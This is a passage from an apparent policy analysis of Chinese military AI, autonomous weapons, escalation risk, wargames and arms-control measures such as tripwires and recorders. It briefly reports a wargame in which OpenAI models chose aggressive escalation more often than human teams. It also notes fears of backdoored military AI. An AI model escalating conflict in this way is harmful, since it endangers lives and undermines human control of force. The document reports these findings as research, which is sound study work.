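Doubts about its officers' abilities could also lead the PLA to rely more on AI. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for tasks its officers often struggle with: judging a situation, understanding what their superiors intend, making operational decisions, deploying forces and handling surprises. Software could help with each of these, and Wang and colleagues suggest watching for that use. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argue that China's leaders may turn to AI to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps.

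Xi Jinping's purges have worsened the shortage of experience. In January 2026 China's defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Of the six people Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin remains, and he spent his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts have a permanent holder.

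The same wish for control is also a reason to keep people in the decision. A Party that doesn't trust its generals to act independently is unlikely to trust a swarm to do so. Cheung cites the PLA's centralized command as a reason full autonomy may come slowly. Leaders who want to punish disobedience also need a person to hold responsible. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, similarly argues that because AI models can't take responsibility for actions, their users need clear lines of accountability.

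Lim found that writers in *PLA Daily* defended human command in operational terms more than 20 times as often as in terms of Party control. He notes that defending the commander's role against algorithms or politicians also defends the standing of professional officers. Some of the insistence on human authority may therefore come from officers protecting their jobs, which makes it a less reliable guide to what Xi will choose.

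The purges could also make the software meant to replace the purged officers less reliable. An officer who has seen his superiors disappear has good reason to report that his unit is ready when it isn't. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 included a warning against "fabricated training results", which suggests that the leadership knows about the problem. If a planning program is trained on such reports, its plans will rely on abilities that units don't have. Lim reviewed eight and a half years of articles and found none that connected political pressure to misreport with the quality of military AI.

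This problem mainly affects software that helps commanders. Lim points out that systems trained on sensor data, such as those that recognize targets, are much less affected because they don't rely mainly on readiness reports, which can be falsified. So the purges may most weaken the AI that commanders use and do little to slow autonomy in a drone's seeker.

Together, these pressures favor a force in which senior leaders keep the large decisions while machines guide or replace people lower down. Such a force would remove some human judgment from its weapons, as the adversary premise predicts, but it still might not be fast. If a swarm needed permission from a distant headquarters to attack and jamming cut the link, it would have to wait, give up or act on an earlier authorization, as American forces would in the same position.

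### China's position at the United Nations

Since 2018 China has told the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though it did not extend this to developing them. In 2022 it submitted a working paper that divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time. The paper lists five characteristics of unacceptable weapons, and on the natural reading a weapon must have all five, so the definition covers very few weapons.

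Consider a swarm that picks its own targets from a list of vehicle types, runs software that engineers fixed before launch, and has a working stop command:

| Characteristic of an unacceptable weapon | Does the swarm have it? |
|---|---|
| It is lethal | Yes |
| No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task | No, a person can stop it |
| Nobody can stop it once it has started | No |
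| It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, it attacks only listed types |
| It learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | No, its software is fixed |

The swarm has only one of the five characteristics, even though it chooses its targets and fires without human approval. Under Directive 3000.09, it would count as an autonomous weapon and would normally need senior review. China could therefore support a ban on what it calls unacceptable weapons and still build most of the systems that American advocates fear. It would give up little, because few armed forces would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately.

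China's diplomatic position keeps open the option of weapons that select their own targets. That isn't evidence that China has decided to use them without supervision, and the requirement that people be able to suspend a weapon suggests a human on the loop. China has accepted a firmer limit on nuclear weapons, agreeing with the United States in November 2024 that people should keep control of the decision to use them.

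The PLA makes similar criticisms of American AI. One of its official social media accounts criticized Google for loosening its limits on military AI in 2025, and the PLA cautioned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. Each side says the other is likely to abandon restraint, but neither accusation is evidence of what the accused side intends.

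### The obstacles Chinese experts name

Chinese experts are often frank about why their plans may fail. In the literature that Wang and colleagues reviewed, they complain most often about a shortage of good data. Researchers lack realistic training data for complex air combat, and underwater sensors produce too little data. China's forces also haven't fought a recent war that could provide more. Engineers propose gathering data from exercises, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that can learn from small samples.

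An opponent will also try to corrupt whatever data there are. Writers in the articles Takagi read noted that reconnaissance produces huge amounts of unlabeled data, some of it false because the enemy uses camouflage and decoys. A program trained on this data may learn the wrong lessons. Some writers thought that only quantum computers could supply enough computing power to keep up with the pace of battle. If they are right, fully automated battle is a distant prospect.

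Chinese researchers also worry that officers don't understand AI well enough to ask it sensible questions or recognize its mistakes. They describe "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only what the software presents. They also fear hidden backdoors, AI hallucinations (confident answers that are false) and errors so unlike human ones that users won't think to look for them. They usually recommend clearer displays and better training for the people who use AI. Both would be less useful to a military that expected to remove those people soon.

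Bresnick found similar worries in the Chinese journals he studied for *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The experts he read were concerned about data, sensors, communications networks and testing.

Poor data and weak testing make an autonomous weapon less trustworthy, which is a reason to keep a human operator. But poor communications are a reason to remove the operator, because a drone that can't reach its operator has to act by itself or fail. Chinese researchers are working on both faster data links and resistance to jamming. If they don't succeed, the PLA may adopt autonomous terminal guidance for the same reason that Ukraine did, regardless of what its newspaper publishes about human authority.

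### What the evidence supports and what would change it

Public evidence supports a limited version of the premise that adversaries will remove human judgment. China is working on weapons that could select and engage targets without human approval, its diplomats have reserved the right to build them, and some of its officers look forward to using them. The PLA will probably field some, particularly for defense against missiles and drones or for attacks where jamming cuts the link to operators.

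There is less evidence for the stronger claim that China will fight with full autonomy and generally take people out of its decisions. No public Chinese order or doctrine adopts this approach, the PLA's newspaper has for years rejected it for command decisions, and the RAND researchers found no reported use of AI to run coordinated attacks. TRADOC's statement comes closest to supporting the claim, but it concerns individual soldiers and gives a motive that has little to do with speed.

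Some kinds of new evidence would matter much more than others:

| New evidence | How it would affect the premise |
|---|---|
| A PLA order or manual that lets weapons attack people or crewed vehicles without approval | Strong support |
| A live-fire exercise in which a swarm keeps choosing new targets after its operators lose the link | Support, mainly about capability |
| Contracts that require an approval step or a stop command | Evidence against the strong version |
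| A binding Chinese rule on human judgment, with reviews like those in Directive 3000.09 | Evidence against it, if units followed the rule |
| More drones, larger swarms or more patents | Little effect, since none of these settles who approves a shot |

A Chinese rule requiring human approval for attacks would be hard to verify because, as Kendall said when he argued against a ban, a digital switch can remove the need for approval. The PLA could train with operators in peacetime and flip the switch in the first hours of a war, and foreign analysts might not find out until the drones attacked. American planners therefore can't treat China's present statements as a guarantee, but the possibility of a later change isn't evidence that Chinese leaders have decided to make it.

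## Whether matching an autonomous opponent makes a force safer

The matching premise is that if China removes the operators from its weapons, the United States must do the same. The premise applies mainly to attacks, because a ship needs automatic fire against a mass of missiles whether a person or a machine launched them.

In March 2016 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines but might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". The United States would then have to decide how best to compete. Paul Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Work also asked how the country would respond if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. Work left the answer open, but copying such an opponent would mean copying its bad decisions too.

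### The choice as a two-by-two table

Each side can keep human approval for its attacks or remove it, so there are four possible outcomes. The scores below are invented to show how the reasoning works:

- A side that removes approval while the other keeps it gains 1 point from being faster.
- The side left with the slower force loses 8.
- A side that removes approval loses 2 through its machines' mistakes, such as shooting down its own aircraft.
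- If both remove approval, neither is faster, and each loses another 3 because the fighting may escalate out of control.

In each cell, the first number is the American score and the second is the Chinese one:

| | China keeps approval | China removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **US keeps approval** | 0, 0 | −8, −1 |
| **US removes approval** | −1, −8 | −5, −5 |

Here the United States should keep approval if China keeps it (0 is better than −1) and remove it if China removes it (−5 is better than −8). Each country would prefer that both keep it, but neither can see what the other's software will do in a war, so each has to guess. If the Americans put the chance of Chinese removal at one in four, keeping approval scores ¼ × −8 = −2 on average, and removing it scores ¼ × −5 + ¾ × −1, which is also −2. If they put the chance any higher, removing approval scores better. Chinese planners can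 make the same calculation, and if they learn that the Americans are nervous, they have more reason to remove approval themselves. Both countries can end up removing approval and scoring −5, although neither wanted to go first.

Other assumptions give other answers:

| Assumptions | Only US removes | Only China removes | Both remove | Best American choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | −1 | −8 | −5 | Do what China does |
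| Speed gains 4 points | +2 | −8 | −5 | Remove approval, whatever China does |
| Speed gains 4, escalation costs 8 | +2 | −8 | −10 | Remove approval only if China keeps it |
| The slower side loses only 4 | −1 | −4 | −5 | Keep approval, whatever China does |

These scores are for America. Matching is therefore a mistake if two automated forces are dangerous enough together, or if the disadvantage of being slower is small enough. If being faster gains a country 4 points and nothing else changes, the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Promises of restraint don't solve that problem, because each country does better by removing human approval even if its opponent keeps it.

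The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) used the same term for the temptation to automate nuclear launch decisions. But in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, NSCAI reasons that countries would have less incentive to build such systems if they were confident that others weren't building them. This matches the first table, where the problem comes from fear that reassurance can relieve.

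Real forces have more than two options, since a commander can drop the approval requirement for shots at drones and keep it for shots at people. The matching premise still depends on the two harms in the table. One is how badly a slower force does, which no public test has measured. The other is how dangerous two fast forces are to each other, which is the subject of a small literature on escalation.

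### How two fast systems could escalate

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gives the fullest version of the escalation argument. Jürgen Altmann is a physicist and Frank Sauer a political scientist, and both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. They imagine a severe crisis in which two swarms operate close together. Each side's software has to react to signs of attack in a split second, since a swarm that waits may be destroyed. A sensor mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, and the swarm evades or fires. The opposing software detects the move or shot and fires back. Both programs may have worked as their designers intended, but nobody could have tested them against each other because rivals don't give each other access to their weapons.

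During the Cold War, leaders had time to check warnings of nuclear attack, because ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Both the United States and the Soviet Union received false warnings, one of them from a training tape that someone had accidentally loaded into a warning system. Scharre gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose satellite warning system reported five American missiles in September 1983. Petrov knew that the system was new and thought that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He called the radar stations, which had detected nothing, and reported a malfunction, although he later said he had thought the odds that the attack was real were about even.

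Petrov's judgment depended on having a few minutes. An operator with three seconds to approve a shot would not have time to call anyone, so requiring approval for each shot would do little to prevent the accident that Altmann and Sauer describe. Their argument better supports a pause before the fighting spreads to new places or new kinds of target. Scharre likewise says autonomous weapons might be acceptable for some battlefield uses, but human control matters most for managing escalation. A person can make sense of an order to defend himself without starting a war. Scharre doubts that AI would understand the consequences in the same way, though he allows that it might.

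Michael Horowitz examined the same danger in "When Speed Kills" (2019). GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarizes a talk in which he traced the effects of autonomous weapons to two features, faster operations and less human control over battlefield choices. In NTI's *Risky Business*, he notes that fighting at machine speed can lead a country to win or lose a war sooner, and he sees a potentially large risk to stability in a crisis. A government that expects a first strike to defeat it within hours has a strong reason to attack before its opponent does.

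Altmann and Sauer also doubt that a lead in autonomy would last. Autonomy is mostly software, which others can copy or steal. The number of countries with armed drones rose from two to ten between 2001 and 2016, and a country that can build a remotely controlled drone doesn't need much more to build a crude autonomous one. If they are right, a country that gains 2 points by being the first to remove human approval will soon drop to −5.

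Others think the danger could make leaders more careful. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article about nuclear risk, points out that governments worried about AI's failures might keep people in the most dangerous roles. It describes the evidence on how militaries will combine AI with nuclear forces as nascent at best. Keeping an operator doesn't guarantee safety either. Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), wrote a fictional history of a war that ends in a limited nuclear exchange even though neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Their story isn't evidence, but it illustrates how people who receive information at machine speed can also make rushed decisions.

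### The comparison with the 2010 flash crash

Scharre calls the feared result a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 6, 2010, when major American stocks and indices suddenly collapsed. High-speed computer trading played an essential part. Automatic safeguards called circuit breakers then suspended the trading and kept the fall from triggering further falls.

A harmless case from 2011 shows how two programs that each look sensible when tested alone can produce an absurd result together. Two Amazon sellers used software that priced an out-of-print biology textbook based on the other's price, and within weeks the price reached $23.7 million. Suppose one program always charges 1.27 times its rival's price and the other charges 0.998 times. Each round then raises the price by about 27 percent, which takes a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds.

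The comparison with markets is weakest on their strongest safeguard, the trading halt. An exchange can stop all traders at once because they all accept its authority. Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that "battlefields lack these fail-safes", and he told 80,000 Hours that nobody can call a timeout in a war. A country can halt its own weapons, but its enemy may keep firing.

The aftermath of the crash gives some support to each side. Regulators added circuit breakers for individual stocks rather than requiring a person to approve every trade again, and the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law suggests that military AI needs similar safeguards. Advocates of autonomy can fairly say that regulators limited fast systems without removing them. But smaller crashes continued, and Altmann and Sauer reported in 2017 that they were happening daily. A market can survive many small failures, but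 even one between two nuclear powers might be disastrous.

### What wargames have found

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, used a wargame to explore whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at the same speed. In the scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in its region, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems. RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems caused unintended escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the machines escalated in ways people didn't expect and couldn't manage.

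The players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had, so removing the operator became a threat in itself. An opponent could easily misread such a signal. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between enemies, especially attempts to de-escalate.

RAND calls the report exploratory, and it rests on one game. The designers didn't run the same crisis again with people approving each action, so the game can't show how much of the escalation came from autonomy. The result also depends on how the game's rules made the imaginary machines behave. The game is good evidence that experts can unintentionally escalate a crisis in this way, but it doesn't establish how likely that is.

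Some proponents of autonomous weapons argue that they are not escalatory because they put fewer soldiers at risk, according to The Forge, an Australian defense publication. Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone much caring. But in the game the fighting went on to kill people, and Wong said the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Leaders may well have more room to back down when they have lost only drones, but they can't count on the fighting stopping before people die.

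A later wargame came close to varying human control directly. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial board game so that companies of American and Russian troops could fight with remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles. But the researchers had to write the vehicles' rules and combat statistics, so any advantage for one type partly reflects their assumptions about it.

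In the largest of these experiments, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, a fictional crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams had to recommend rules for using a new AI weapon. Some learned that it was highly accurate and others that it wasn't, and the training of its crew varied too. Neither difference had a detectable effect on their recommendations. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the result is worrying because it suggests leaders might remove human approval from weapons that haven't proved reliable.

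In the second part, the president had used the weapon whatever the team advised, and a misfire had killed some of the militia. Human teams that had tried to calm the crisis in the first part still had about a 65 percent chance of choosing aggressive actions in the second. The figures for three OpenAI models, now several generations old, were 73, 85 and 86 percent, with margins of error that overlap the human one. The human teams had time to talk, so a pause may not be enough to stop people from escalating.

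### Whether autonomy deters an attack

Advocates can answer that a force known to be slow invites attack, so keeping human approval might cause the war it is supposed to restrain. If Chinese leaders thought they could destroy an American fleet while its officers were still approving shots, they would be more tempted to try. On this view, an autonomous American force would keep the peace by removing their hope of a quick victory.

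A December 2023 game at George Mason University simulated a conflict over Taiwan to compare how people and AI make decisions in a crisis. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes how human players representing China put growing pressure on two American security councils, one made up of people and the other run by generative AI, and responded to each separately. The game didn't directly test whether weapons that fire without approval deter an attack.

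RAND's game suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. One likely reason is that an enemy who sinks a crewed ship has killed people and must expect a much harsher response than one who sinks a drone.

Deterrence also requires the opponent to know about the threat. Satellite images can show ships and launchers, but not whether a missile's software will wait for a person's approval. Horowitz's thought experiment about the Cuban missile crisis raised the same difficulty. Announcing that American weapons no longer need human approval might convince China, but it would also make China see more danger and push it toward removing its own operators.

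The threat may not be believable in a crisis over Taiwan, the one that matters most, either. The Belfer Center considers a blockade China's most likely strategy against Taiwan, and thinks senior American officials would probably limit fully autonomous weapons during one because of the risk of escalation.

Altmann and Sauer add that autonomous swarms may tempt their owners to attack, because the swarms are cheap, keep soldiers out of danger, and are hard to stop when they arrive from many directions. If both sides have them, each can deter the other but also has a reason to attack first. A force that can survive a first strike and still fight deters more safely, because it has no need to hurry.

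### Answers other than matching

Several measures could protect a force from an autonomous opponent without removing its own operators:

| Response | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More interceptors | Stops more of the incoming weapons | The attacker can send more weapons too |
| Jamming | Disrupts navigation and the links between drones | An autonomous drone has no operator link to cut |
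| Dispersal | Gives the attacker more places to search and hit | Scattered units are harder to supply and defend |
| Hardening | Lets shelters and equipment survive some hits | It costs money and does little for forces on the move |
| Deception | Draws weapons toward decoys | The opponent can update its software |
| Agreed limits | Reduce each side's fear of the other | States can cheat, and outsiders may not notice |

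If 100 drones attack a base that has 60 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of hitting, the base will stop about 48 and the other 52 will get through. Removing human approval doesn't help if the crew already has time to fire all 60, but 40 more interceptors would stop about 32 more drones. If the crew can't fire them all in time, automatic fire is valuable, but US policy already accepts this defensive use.

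Jamming is less useful against a fully autonomous opponent, which is the kind advocates fear. Altmann and Sauer list lasers and microwaves among the countermeasures under development, along with simpler ones such as nets and fences, which might stop both remotely piloted and autonomous drones. They also warn that militaries see saturation attacks as a way to overwhelm any kind of defense, including automatic ones.

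Dispersal works whether a human or a machine approves the enemy's shots. If ten aircraft are spread among forty identical shelters, an attacker who can't tell which are occupied has to hit all forty instead of ten. Hardening the shelters multiplies the number of weapons needed again.

Deception is the one response that may work better against an autonomous opponent. A human operator might notice that decoy tanks haven't moved for three days or give off no heat. Software that recognizes tanks by shape may attack the decoys every time, and in a large swarm it can repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone corrects it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect clever enemies to exploit this weakness. But without access to the enemy's software, planners can't be sure a trick will work. A fooled weapon may also hit something worse than a decoy, such as a row of buses.

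In the two-by-two table, these measures reduce the 8 points that the slower side loses. If they halve that loss, keeping approval becomes the better choice even when China has removed its own. But they mostly help a force survive. A force that has to find and destroy mobile launchers before they fire may still be at a disadvantage if it is slower, and would need a faster way to attack.

Such a force could also keep tested automation in reserve, as Kendall's point about the single switch implies. It would then be slower only until its leaders turned the automation on. China would have reason to fear that option, just as the United States fears that China has the same one.

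### Tripwires and agreed limits

The National Security Commission on AI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, but warned that their "unchecked global use" could cause unintended escalation and make crises less stable. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same promise from Russia and China. It also called for talks with both countries about AI and escalation, standards of practice agreed with allies, and research on how to verify limits on these weapons and slow their spread. The commissioners accepted that nobody could verify the nuclear promise, but thought it might still calm fears. China and the United States agreed on a version of it in November 2024.

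Klare (2021) reports in *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* that arms control experts who met with the commission's representatives in November 2020 proposed automated "tripwires" that would block escalatory moves until a person approved them. According to Klare, the commission adopted all of the group's recommendations in some form. A tripwire might let software defend a carrier group by itself but require an officer's approval before it struck the Chinese mainland or anything connected with nuclear forces. A country can install tripwires without anyone else's consent, which partly makes up for the lack of an outside authority that could halt a war as an exchange halts trading. The drawback is that its forces would have to wait for approval to escalate even if the enemy had already escalated.

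Tripwires could also make automation more tempting. If they cut the penalty for escalation in the first table from 3 points to 1, the score when both sides remove human approval improves from −5 to −3. But each side would then do better by removing approval if it thought the chance of the other doing so was above one in six, instead of one in four. Tripwires are still worth having, but they work best alongside measures that make a slower force less vulnerable.

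Another wargame tested rules that a country could adopt alone. The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution set it in a future South China Sea crisis, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that the experts favored new safety rules for uncrewed vehicles even if China refused to adopt them or broke a promise to follow them. The article compares this to driving carefully among reckless drivers, which makes a crash less likely but doesn't rule it out. Tom Shugart, the retired submarine commander who convened the game, thought the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its vehicles that way anyway. The rules mainly concern accidents and close encounters, so a country could lose more by giving up a faster attack.

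Altmann and Sauer want a binding ban on weapons that make life-and-death decisions without human control. They also consider a narrower deal between the leading powers, which would limit encounters between swarms and bar attacks on nuclear weapons, but they doubt that any country able to build such swarms would accept the loss of capability. Under either agreement, a state could restore automatic fire by changing its software, which is the problem Kendall raised.

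They propose checking afterward. Each weapon would carry a "glass box", a recorder with a public design that stores the sensor data and human commands leading up to each attack. The state would keep the record, and the box would save a time-stamped code computed from it that would reveal any later tampering. If another country suspected a violation, an international body could ask for the record. This could settle what happened in a peacetime clash between two drones, but it would do much less to assure an American commander that China won't remove its operators on the first night of a war.
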